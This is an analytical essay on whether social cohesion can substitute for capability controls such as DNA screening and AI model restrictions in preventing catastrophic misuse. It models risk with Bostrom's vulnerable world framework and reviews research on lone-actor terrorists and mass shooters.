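# Can social cohesion substitute for capability controls against catastrophic misuse?

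## What are the two approaches being compared?

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or the failure of systems that a society depends on, such as its power grid or hospitals. Such an attack requires someone who both wants to commit it and is able to. Governments and companies can reduce the ability by limiting access to the knowledge, materials and services that an attack requires. They can also reduce the desire by improving the conditions in which a few people come to want mass harm. Criminologists have argued over a version of this choice since at least 1980. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it more pressing because the people with the worst intentions have mostly lacked the skill to act on them, and AI may remove that accidental protection.

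Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He suspects that the motive and the ability to cause mass harm have tended not to occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, and so has a lot to lose. Exceptions include Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who appears to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. A sufficiently capable AI model could give a specialist's skill to the "disturbed loner" who has the motive, and developers' tests suggest that models already give some help of this kind.

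Amodei's inverse relation between motive and ability is a conjecture, supported by a few famous cases and no data. But even a weak relation would be enough for the argument, which requires only that more people would like to cause mass harm than can. If lack of skill no longer stops the people who would like to, preventing mass harm requires either keeping the means from them in some other way or reducing their number.

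### The terms

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. It also differs from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its users never gave it. In a case of misuse the system may do exactly what its user asks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the point schematically:

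effective capability = f (user's own capability, AI's capability, outside access)

"Outside access" includes tools, information and materials. The function has no measured values, and AI assistance does not necessarily improve performance, but the function is useful for showing that a control can act on either the AI or the outside access. It does not include what the user wants. Uplift is the difference that AI makes to the user's capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring it against what a determined person could already do with public documents, search engines and ordinary software.

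Capability controls limit who can obtain the knowledge, AI assistance, materials or services needed for an attack. For example, a company that makes DNA to order may check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens before shipping it. An AI developer might offer its best model for finding software flaws only to customers whose identity and purpose it has verified. Many of these controls, like DNA screening, don't involve the AI model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies physical controls and supply-chain security as "societal safeguards". That label is confusing here because these measures don't make a society more cohesive.

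Social cohesion means trust between people and in institutions, material security, and ties to family and community. If a laboratory technician grew isolated and bitter over a lost promotion, a cohesive workplace might settle the grievance fairly and help the technician find treatment. Similarly, a youth scheme could find a mentor and paid security work for a teenager who has started breaking into other people's computer systems. Both people would keep their skills, but the hope is that they would no longer want to use them for harm.

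### Motive and capability on the misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages, which they call the misuse chain. An actor first acquires the capabilities, both the AI and whatever else the act requires. The misuse then causes harm. The last stage covers consequences for the perpetrator and remedies for victims. Each stage allows a different kind of intervention. With fake sexual images of real people, for example, a developer can stop its image generator from producing them, a social media platform can find and remove them, and a court can punish whoever made them. The journal version of the paper, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), adds DNA synthesis screening as an example of a control on something other than AI.

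This chain starts with capability and assumes that a malicious actor exists. Other work on AI risk mostly does the same. For intentional harm, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends customer checks, disruption of malicious use, stronger security for models and computer systems, safety cases (structured arguments that safeguards are adequate), and dual-use governance. None of these measures would make anyone less inclined to attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) say in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the effects of AI depend on social context, but the remedies they single out are robustness, methods for controlling AI systems, and good governance.

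A chain from intent to harm therefore needs a step before the three that Anderljung and Hazell describe. Social cohesion acts mainly on that first step, and capability controls act on the next one.

Punishment is harder to place because it happens last, but the threat of it works earlier, on people who have not yet acted. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by using a longer chain, in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, and the use causes an initial harm and then a wider impact. The paper puts the threat of punishment just before use, among measures that make a harmful act harder or "more costly compared to relevant alternatives". A steady job and a family might make an attack costlier in the same sense, although for cyberterrorism the measures the paper suggests at this point are international justice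 agreements and better detection of intrusions. Deterrence still differs from cohesion, because a person deterred by the threat of prison may want to attack as much as ever.

Vaccines, backup systems and repair plans are part of resilience, a society's ability to limit the damage of an attack and recover from it. A cohesive society may well be more resilient, but that is a separate benefit from having fewer attackers.

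### What a restriction costs, and when it is worth it

Almost any barrier to misuse also gets in the way of somebody's legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use trade-off, and they propose to judge an intervention by the product of two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

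When the product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than the good it destroys, leaving aside what it costs to run.

As a hypothetical example, suppose people use a model for a million legitimate purposes and ten harmful ones, and the average harmful use does 10,000 times as much damage as the average legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.1. A total ban stops every use, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is 0.1, which means the good it destroys is ten times the harm it prevents. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful uses and 1% of the legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 90, so the product is 9. If the average harmful use were a hundred times worse, the value ratio would be 10, and even a total ban would do more good than harm.

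Social cohesion would affect this calculation by reducing the number of misuses. In the high-damage version of the example, it would have to cut that number more than tenfold before the ban stopped being worthwhile, and more than 900-fold before the filter did. So if cohesion weakens the case for any controls, it will weaken the case for blunt ones long before precise ones. These figures are illustrative. Anderljung and Hazell list empirical estimates of the trade-off as work still to be done, and for events as rare as catastrophes, the number of misuses would be the hardest quantity to estimate.

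Capability controls tend to be blunt because they apply before the user has acted. The developer of a model often cannot tell whether a question about breaking into a particular network comes from a criminal or from a professional the network's owner has hired to test it. The police, who get involved later, know what the person did. Newer techniques have reduced this problem but not removed it. Machine unlearning, for example, suppresses a model's abilities in a chosen dangerous field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that it makes models safer but sacrifices some beneficial uses. Cyber capability is especially hard to control this way because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* pointed out in its November 2025 update, the coding skill that makes a model valuable to honest programmers would also be useful to an attacker.

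For this reason Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary for general readers, advise policymakers to prefer measures at the later stages where they can. The case for restricting a capability becomes strong, in their view, when some or all of these conditions hold:

- the harm from misuse is very large;
- measures at other stages do not work well enough alone;
- a way exists to restrict the capability without much damage to legitimate use.

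They think AI models that can predict new toxins meet the test. An attacker could strike almost anywhere, the harm could be severe, and responding afterward would be too late. A developer could keep such a model behind an interface that withholds the most toxic results, and could approve exceptions for researchers working on countermeasures. Fraudulent emails aimed at a particular person are a weaker case, because they look much like ordinary correspondence and better email filters may do more good than any limit on the model.

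Anderljung and Hazell had harm mitigation and punishment in mind when they wrote about "other stages". If the chain also includes intent, social cohesion is another possible intervention. If cohesion alone prevented enough attacks, the second condition would not be met, and much of the argument for restriction would no longer hold.

### Social and situational prevention

Criminologists call these approaches social and situational crime prevention, and have far more experience testing them. In the guidelines that the United Nations Economic and Social Council adopted in *Action to promote effective crime prevention* (2002), social crime prevention promotes well-being through social, economic, health and educational measures, above all for children and young people. Situational crime prevention reduces opportunities for crime, raises the risk of being caught and reduces the reward. Neither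 approach, as the guidelines define it, includes law enforcement or sentencing.

Tonry and Farrington (1995), in *Strategic Approaches to Crime Prevention*, thought the word "social" covered two approaches too different to share a label. Developmental prevention tries to stop individuals from acquiring a disposition to offend, while community prevention changes conditions in the places where they live. The difference matters for catastrophic misuse because helping small children, however effective, changes the number of adult attackers only after many years, and a neighbourhood scheme may never reach someone whose social life is entirely online.

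In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) argues for preventing crime by changing the settings in which it occurs, rather than by improving society to cure criminal tendencies. A crime requires both a motivated offender and an opportunity, and Clarke criticizes criminology for studying the offender and neglecting the opportunity. Situational prevention alters the setting of one specific kind of crime to make the act harder, riskier, less rewarding or less easy to excuse. Clarke was writing against an established view. In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) had described many of his colleagues as believing that physical barriers only suppress an impulse, which then comes out on another occasion and perhaps in a worse form, and that creating jobs and reviving communities work much better. Criminologists call the switch to another target, method, time or place displacement.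 The belief that displacement defeats physical barriers is the oldest argument for putting social measures first.

Capability controls are a form of situational prevention, since they make the act harder whatever the offender wants. Clarke and Newman applied this approach to political violence in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* and included control of the tools and weapons that terrorists use. Capability controls fit Clarke's definition imperfectly, because it covers measures tailored to highly specific crimes, and a restriction on a general-purpose AI model can affect millions of people doing unrelated things.

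Counter-terrorism policymakers rarely choose between the two approaches. In *Terrorism Prevention as Situational Crime Prevention*, Schmid (2012) sets out Tore Bjørgo's nine-element model, which includes promoting norms against violence and reducing root causes as well as disrupting plots, protecting targets and removing terrorists' capacity to act. The model is a reasonable guide to what a government might do, but it does not show how much of one element would make up for the lack of another.

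### Substitute or complement

People who favour social cohesion as an answer to catastrophic misuse may be making any of three claims, which require very different evidence.

The strongest claim is that cohesion can fully substitute for capability controls. On this view, a society could leave dangerous capabilities open to everyone and be as safe as it would be with controls, because practically nobody would want to misuse them. For this to be true, cohesion would have to reach even the people in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, those who would destroy civilisation at high cost to themselves. It would also have to reach such people abroad, because pathogens and malicious software cross borders. Amodei thinks it is rash to count on the motive being rare, because it "only has to materialize once".

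A more modest claim is that cohesion can partly substitute for controls, so that each gain in cohesion permits somewhat looser controls at the same level of risk. The calculation with the two ratios shows that this is coherent. It requires a measured effect on the relevant kind of offender, large enough to offset a particular loosening. The effect would also have to last. Anderljung and Hazell warn that nobody can take back an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to run and alter. Trust and employment can fall again within a few years, and the model would still be in circulation.

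The third claim is that cohesion is a complement to controls, worth having alongside them but no reason to relax them. Amodei describes the relation between DNA screening and safeguards on AI models the same way. But writers also use "complement" for arrangements that involve some substitution. Bernardi and colleagues call societal adaptation a complement to limits on AI capabilities, but they also argue that more adaptation would let developers release models more openly, which makes it a partial substitute as well.

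Showing that social cohesion complements capability controls takes less evidence than showing that it can replace them, because a complement need only stop some attackers whom the controls would have missed. The number of such attackers will probably grow. Bernardi and colleagues note that training a model like GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, so a restriction that works on a few large developers today may not work on many smaller ones later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner therefore calls the period before a dangerous capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to build defences. Work on social cohesion could begin in the same period, but much of it, and certainly anything that starts with children, would take longer to have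 an effect than the buffer is likely to last.

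## How much does risk fall when fewer people want to cause a catastrophe?

Where social cohesion works, it reduces the number of people who want to commit an attack. How much this lowers the risk depends on how many such people remain and how much damage each could do. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), concludes that the reduction in risk may be very small for the most dangerous technologies. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%.

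### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some respects). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom regards this as an open question, though he thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable.

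The danger comes from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody opposes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have the usual wide range of motives. The apocalyptic residual, at the far end of that range, consists of actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. They might act out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom argues that humanity is so large and varied that somebody will choose almost any act, however self-defeating. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no threat of punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and Bostrom offers no survey or count of cases to support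 it.

To show what people who want to cause a catastrophe could do, Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from household materials. One person could not have ruined the world, but hundreds acting separately might each have destroyed a city. He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that such people make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

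One possible response is to change what people want, which Bostrom calls preference modification. Social cohesion is a mild form of it. He sees little promise in it against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Some technologies might need only one willing user anywhere in the world to cause a catastrophe, so reducing the number of such people from 8,000 to one would not prevent it. Others might need a willing person in each of several hundred cities, but those people would still be a tiny fraction of humanity.

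### Where the 5% or 10% comes from

Bostrom explains the reasoning behind his estimate but doesn't show the calculation. Nobody knows how destructive a future black-ball technology would be. If it let an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks it might be about equally likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. He suggests treating the number of attackers needed for devastation in the same way, with equal probability for each order of magnitude (a log-uniform prior). Needing between 1 and 10 attackers is then as likely as needing between 10 and 100.

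Let N be the number of willing people and K the number needed. Devastation follows if N is at least as large as K. Halving N therefore prevents it only when K lies between N/2 and N. On a logarithmic scale, the width of that interval is

log10(N) − log10(N/2) = log10(2) ≈ 0.3

By definition, a Type-1 vulnerability exists only if the actual residual, of size N, is large enough to cause devastation, so K, the size needed, can be at most N. If the possible values of K are spread evenly across D orders of magnitude, halving N removes 0.3/D of the risk. That is 10% for three orders of magnitude and 5% for six, which matches Bostrom's range. Even a tenfold cut in N would remove only a third of the risk in the first case and a sixth in the second.

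This result is an average over very different situations. Suppose that each of 8,000 willing people could kill a million others. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity is 1.2 billion deaths, so 1,200 attackers would be enough. Halving the residual would leave 4,000, more than three times the number required, and the risk would not fall. If the technology were weaker and devastation took 5,000 attackers, the same halving would eliminate the risk. The figure of 5% or 10% reflects ignorance about which kind of situation a new technology will create, so anyone who knew more about the technology should use a different figure.

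### Adding access and success

Bostrom's estimate concerns a technology that an average person can already use. For most dangerous technologies today, nearly all the people who might want to cause a catastrophe are unable to. A simple model can include this. Let c be the share of the N willing people who can get what they need to act, and s the share of those who succeed in a given year. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is then

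L = N × c × s

Each willing person has a chance of c × s of succeeding. If these chances are small and independent, the probability that nobody succeeds is very close to exp(−L), and the probability of at least one catastrophe in the year is

P = 1 − exp(−L)

The table takes N as 8,000, one person per million, and varies how easy an attack is. All of the values are illustrative.

| c × s | Expected successes a year (L) | Yearly risk | Yearly risk with N halved | Yearly risk with access cut a thousandfold |
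|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0008% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 3.9% | 0.008% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55% | 33% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 0.8% |

When an attack is very hard, a social programme that halves the number of people willing to attempt it would halve the risk, which would be very valuable. If the attack becomes a thousand times easier, the same programme lowers the yearly risk only from 99.97% to 98.2%. It cuts the expected number of successful attacks from eight a year to four, but at least one is still almost certain. Cutting access a thousandfold would bring the yearly risk back to about 0.8%.

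The average wait for the first catastrophe, 1/L years, is a fairer measure of what halving N achieves. Halving N always doubles this wait. In the top row of the table, the wait rises from 125 years to 250, which is long enough for new defences to appear, while in the bottom row it rises from six and a half weeks to thirteen.

Controls on capability are not better in principle. Motive and capability enter the formula symmetrically, so a thousandfold cut in N would reduce risk as much as a thousandfold cut in c. The better target is whichever factor people can change by orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold cut in N would mean reducing the number of willing people in the entire world from 8,000 to eight.

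Access to catastrophic weapons has varied by orders of magnitude. Bostrom points out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that, so far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one, mainly because the necessary material is so difficult to produce. If household materials had been enough, the century would have gone very differently, even with the same distribution of human motives. Access can also increase by orders of magnitude, which is what Amodei fears from AI. If AI made an attack ten times easier while social cohesion halved the number of willing people, L would still rise fivefold.

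A large cut in access may not be achievable either. Bostrom is almost as doubtful about restricting the means as about changing motives, because limits on materials fail if the ingredients are already everywhere, and other scientists can rediscover a secret. His general remedy is preventive policing, meaning surveillance close enough to catch anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, which would lower s in the model. He describes a world in which everyone wears a device that continuously uploads video and sound for AI to analyse. This would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges the danger of totalitarianism and doesn't settle whether such a system would be desirable overall. His case against relying on better motives therefore doesn't necessarily support restricting AI models. Such restrictions would help only while they kept some necessary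 part of an attack out of reach.

### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that motive and skill are unrelated. If Amodei is right that they rarely occur together, c is lower among willing people than in the general population. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the skill to carry out some attack, but only one in a million of those who want to carry it out does. A tool that gave willing people enough skill to close this gap would raise L a hundredfold without making anyone more hostile, so past safety would be a poor guide to future risk.

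Wanting to cause a catastrophe can also lead people to acquire the capability. Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. A group can also have all the skills it needs even when no single member does. For groups like these, c may be much higher than for an isolated person with the same wish.

The effect of a social programme also depends on whether the people it persuades have the skill to cause a catastrophe. If only eight of 8,000 willing people are able to act, a programme that changes the minds of 4,000 others does nothing for safety, while one that dissuades those eight removes the whole immediate risk. The average reduction in violent attitudes, however well measured, would not show whether the programme had reached those eight.

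N is also unlikely to stay constant. Bostrom expects more people to consider an act of mass destruction once somebody has shown that it is possible, because it becomes a "culturally salient affordance". A single attack could therefore undo years of progress in reducing N. N also depends on the act. Some hackers have been willing to disable a city's services for ransom, but Bostrom is sure that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. If only one person in a hundred million were willing, N would be 80, and the yearly risk in the bottom row of the table would be 7.7% instead of near certainty. At that level, halving N would again almost halve the risk. A plausible error in the initial estimate of N thus matters more than any reduction a social programme is likely to achieve.

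The assumption that one success is enough has the largest effect on the result. Bostrom illustrates it with two imaginary technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year of work, with the same number of people willing to use them. One produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape, and this might not count as a civilisational vulnerability. The other produces a biological agent that could kill billions after one release, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

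If devastation required ten successful attacks in the same year, and L was 8, the probability would be about 28%. Halving N would reduce it to 0.8%, a far greater improvement than in any row of the table. But if L was 80, halving it to 40 would make practically no difference. Reducing the number of willing people therefore lowers the risk greatly when L is close to the threshold, but hardly at all when L is well above it. The log-uniform prior spreads its probability across both regions, which is why Bostrom's estimate is low but above zero.

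Reducing N looks more worthwhile if each catastrophe would be terrible but survivable, because people would then care about how many occurred as well as whether any did. Halving N cuts the expected number from eight a year to four, and it would still halve the number however easy attacks became. Bostrom's pessimism about changing motives applies to dangers that end in general ruin, and it would be a mistake to extend it to smaller attacks.

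The number of successful attacks needed to cause a catastrophe depends on more than the technology. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calls simple, cheap methods of causing immense destruction "recipes for ruin". Nielsen once thought that the laws of physics and a society's level of technology determined whether such recipes existed, but he now thinks that other facts about the world matter too. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Vaccination could therefore mean that a pandemic takes many releases of a pathogen instead of one, and reducing the number of attackers would then lower the risk more.

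Nielsen also proposes a rough opposite to Bostrom's view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable. He regards the two views as ends of a continuum. Near the friendly end, attacks stay hard and the top row of the table applies, so any reduction in hostile intent reduces risk by a matching amount. Advocates of social cohesion who believe the world is near that end have good reason to expect more from cohesion than Bostrom does. But that belief is about technology, so evidence about communities cannot establish it.

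### When only a few people have access

Bostrom makes one exception to his doubts about changing motives. A new technology may at first be so difficult to use that only a small, identifiable group could misuse it, such as scientists trained in a particular type of laboratory. Screening applicants for jobs in those laboratories more closely could then make "a meaningful dent" in the risk for the first few years.

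If 20,000 people worldwide have access and one in a million would misuse it, the expected number of people both willing and able is 0.02. Screening that turned away half of those who would misuse it would reduce that number to 0.01 and cut the risk by almost half. Employers can also examine each of the 20,000 individually, which no government could do for eight billion people.

The United States introduced checks of this sort after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess whether employees are suitable to have access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. Bostrom points out that without international coordination, a malicious person can look for a country with laxer rules. He adds that the checks focus on access to biological samples, while information and technology are increasingly the greater worry. AI assistance makes this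 second weakness worse, since a person who gets expert help from a model does not need to apply for a laboratory job.

Screening is a capability control that uses evidence about motive. Bostrom discusses it under preference modification, but a rejected applicant may remain as hostile as before. Social cohesion could similarly reduce the risk from people who already have access, through fair management and support for employees in trouble, and it would need to reach only thousands of people. Either measure would mostly gain time, because once an average person could use the technology, the relevant population would again be everyone.

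The same reasoning makes Bostrom more hopeful about states. If only two superpowers can start a catastrophic war, a change of attitude in one of them may be decisive. He suggests that a dangerous military technology would cause much less alarm if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### Could moral enhancement shrink the residual?

If ordinary social measures cannot reduce the number of willing people a thousandfold, a more drastic change in human motives might. Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend this idea, which they first proposed in 2008, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. Moral enhancement means improving people's motives, for example by strengthening altruism or the sense of justice. Education already does this to some extent, but they think it is probably insufficient and want research into genetic and other biological methods.

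Persson and Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved in small societies whose simple tools affected only their immediate surroundings. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world, and they expect that perhaps millions of individuals will gain it in this century. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity wanted to use this power, the population is so large that it would be bound to include some who did, unless moral enhancement became widespread. Their 2008 paper concluded that safe and effective enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. Gibson (2020) reports in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* that their more recent work has moved away from compulsion.

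Their premises correspond to the bottom row of the table. If eight million people could destroy the world and one in a million of them wanted to, that would be eight people. If each would succeed within a year, enhancement would have to reduce that proportion to one in a billion to bring the yearly risk below 1%.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) objects that moral enhancement could leave the danger in place even if everybody received it. Persson and Savulescu had written that enhancement must extend "to all of us" to eliminate the risk, but had claimed only that it could reduce malevolence. By their own reasoning, one malevolent person is enough to cause a catastrophe. Harris adds that a catastrophe might come from accident or stupidity, which better motives would not prevent. He also objects to the loss of the freedom to do wrong, without which he sees no virtue in doing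 right.

Harris has more confidence in education and other familiar methods than in biological enhancement. He says racism has declined dramatically in a hundred years through education, law and public disapproval, which is a reasonable example of social influence changing attitudes on a large scale. But he also says that a minority still holds virulently racist views. When one person can cause a catastrophe, the risk depends on the minority whose attitudes don't change, so his objection to biological enhancement also applies to the methods he prefers.

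Persson and Savulescu reply that they called moral enhancement necessary for removing the danger but never called it sufficient. They say that incompetence may be just as serious a problem, and that enhancement could still be worth having if it "substantially reduced" immorality without erasing it. They also don't want science to stop, since the research they favour depends on it. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but in the example with eight million capable people, a treatment that removed 90% of malevolent intent would still leave a 55% yearly risk of catastrophe.

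Their claim that enhancement is necessary also depends on the assumption that the spread of destructive power is practically irreversible. If governments or companies could keep access limited, they could reduce risk by the same amount without changing anyone's character. The assumption is more plausible for knowledge that is already public than for a capability only a few organisations have.

The two sides also disagree about whether many well-meaning people can make up for a few malicious ones. Persson and Savulescu hold that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Harris cites as counterexamples the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a 2009 flight carrying 290 people, and the eradication of smallpox. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer must happen to be present when a threat arises, while most people who drive could kill several others on any day.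 The smallpox campaign took ten years and had to cover every country. Their reply is convincing on this point. A kinder population will contain more people willing to stop an attack, but few of them will ever be in a position to do so.

Gibson argues by analogy with vaccination that moral enhancement need not be universal. Vaccines can protect even unvaccinated people, because an infection stops spreading once enough others are immune. Bad behaviour also spreads from person to person. Gibson cites a workplace study by Foulk and colleagues, which found that one person's rudeness can affect people who never met that person. If enough people volunteered for moral enhancement, immoral behaviour might therefore decline even among those who refused it.

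The herd immunity argument is the best reason to expect partial measures to have a disproportionately large effect, and it applies to social cohesion as well as to drugs. It would work well against an ideology that recruits through personal contact. But rudeness at work is very different from mass murder, and Gibson expects some destructive behaviour to keep arising spontaneously after the chain of transmission has broken. He accepts that herd immunity would not directly stop a determined individual or small group, and that police and counter-terrorism services would still have to. He also says that the threshold is unknown and could be high enough to require compulsion after all.

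Even an effective treatment would need an institution to run it, and Andersson argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, that institution will be deficient too. One reader replied that universal treatment might not be necessary, because many people would choose enhancement to help their careers if employers preferred enhanced candidates for jobs that require trust, such as policing and medicine. If laboratories and AI companies hired this way, the effect would resemble Bostrom's screening and would have the same limit once people outside those workplaces gained access.

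In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon quote Elizabeth Fenton's dilemma that research into enhancement adds to the knowledge a malicious minority could exploit, but without the research the enhancement will never exist. In the model, this means c may rise years before N begins to fall. Carter and Gordon doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement are separable, because wisdom is part of both thinking well and living well. If they are right, making people better thinkers is less dangerous on average than Persson and Savulescu suppose, but that is little reassurance when the danger comes from a few exceptions.

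Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), attributes war, terrorism and climate change mostly to deep economic and political inequalities within and between nations, so he thinks that altering people's motives biologically addresses the wrong cause. Some societies, he says, have avoided or contained many of these threats for long periods without doing this. He also argues that a government able to alter its citizens' motives could use that power to make them docile, and that the democratic safeguards needed to prevent this might be enough to deal with the original threats.

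Sparrow's position is the closest of the critics' to the case for social cohesion. It is most persuasive about war and climate change, where large numbers of ordinary people, or a few governments, respond to incentives that institutions can alter. For a technology that a single person could use to cause a catastrophe, the argument holds only if fairer institutions would also change the minds of the very unusual people who want mass death.

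## Who carries out lone attacks, and do weak social ties explain them?

Who these people are determines whether fairer institutions or closer communities could change their minds. Nobody has a sample of people who want to destroy civilisation, so the evidence comes from the nearest real cases: terrorists who acted alone, mass shooters, and the few people who have attacked others with chemical or biological agents. Isolation is common among the shooters but less consistently so among the terrorists. The best-known chemical and biological attackers belonged to close communities or held good jobs.

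A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group. *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a systematic review of 109 sources by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, cites a count by Ramón Spaaij in which lone actors committed 1.8% of terrorist attacks in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010. They have since become more prominent. By 2018, the police agency Europol regarded every completed Islamist attack in Europe as the work of a lone actor, according to *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe* by Craciunas and Muro.

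### No common profile

Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. Each had died in the attempt or been convicted for it. Three coders worked separately, using news reports, sworn statements and some first-hand accounts, and then reconciled their answers.

The offenders studied had no uniform profile. Most were men, but their ages ranged from 15 to 69. Half were single and 24% were married. Half had a job, 40% had none, and the rest were students. About 41% had a criminal conviction, 31% had a history of mental health problems, and 8% held a doctorate.

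Welner, a psychiatrist, sets out these figures in a review of *Bombing Alone* and doubts that the offenders were as varied as they look. A married man may feel little attachment to his wife, and a graduate in a poor job may feel as much of a failure as someone with no job. Welner also points out that only 25% had financial problems, and concludes that terrorists recruit people who are alienated rather than merely poor. That conclusion rests more on professional experience than on the data. If it is right, material security will prevent fewer attacks than the other parts of social cohesion.

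Kenyon and colleagues review a much larger literature and reach the same conclusion about profiles. Lone actors tend to be male and under 50, but so do most other criminals. In *Lone-actor terrorism*, a later synthesis of the field, Gill adds that their traits and behavior are much like those of mass murderers who have no political cause.

For this reason some researchers now study all such offenders together, under the term "lone actor grievance-fuelled violence". *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* explains that the term covers lone terrorists as well as people who attack over a purely personal grievance. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* argues that sorting attackers into types hides what they have in common. It cites a systematic review of five types: lone-actor terrorists, workplace attackers, school shooters, rampage shooters and violent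 "incels" (men who are hostile to women because they cannot find a partner).

That review drew on 78 studies and identified nine risk factors:

- sociodemographic background;
- social ties;
- rejection by other people;
- mental illness;
- personality traits too mild to count as a disorder;
- strain;
- grievances;
- emotional traits and states;
- ways of thinking.

Stronger communities might affect several of these factors, especially social ties, rejection and strain. But a list of factors that recur among attackers does not show how much each one matters, or how many people have all nine and never hurt anybody.

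### How isolated are they?

Estimates of isolation vary widely. Gill and colleagues found it in just over half of their cases. De Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker (2016), in *Analysing Personal Characteristics of Lone-Actor Terrorists*, found it to be much less common among 120 European perpetrators. Lankford and Silva (2025), in *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters*, studied everyone who committed a public mass shooting in the United States from 2000 to 2024, counting only shootings that killed at least four people and did not arise from another crime, such as a robbery.

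| Group | Socially isolated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 119 lone-actor terrorists, US and Europe | 53% | Gill and colleagues |
| 120 lone-actor terrorists, Europe, 2000–2014 | 29% | de Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker |
| Religiously inspired members of the European sample | 9% | de Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker |
| Right-wing members of the European sample | 33% | de Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker |
| School shooters in the European sample | 75% | de Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker |
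| 123 public mass shooters, US, 2000–2024 | 46% | Lankford and Silva |

The gap between 53% and 29% may reflect differences in how coders defined isolation as much as differences between the offenders. Comparisons within the European sample are more informative because all the attackers were coded with the same codebook. Religiously inspired attackers were rarely isolated and often had strong ties to fellow believers. School shooters were usually isolated, and many had been bullied, but the sample included very few of them, and the reported percentages would fit a group as small as eight.

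Even the isolated terrorists had often been in touch with other extremists. Of Gill and colleagues' 119 cases, 48% had met members of a wider political network face to face and 35% had dealt with them online. In just over 80% of cases somebody else knew about the grievance, so few offenders can have been completely cut off. Kenyon and colleagues cite Schuurman and others' study of 55 lone actors, in which 62% had earlier contacts in radical circles and 78% received encouragement from outside supporters. Welner answers that 65% of Gill's cases had no online dealings with activists, which seems a low level of involvement for people prepared to kill for a cause.

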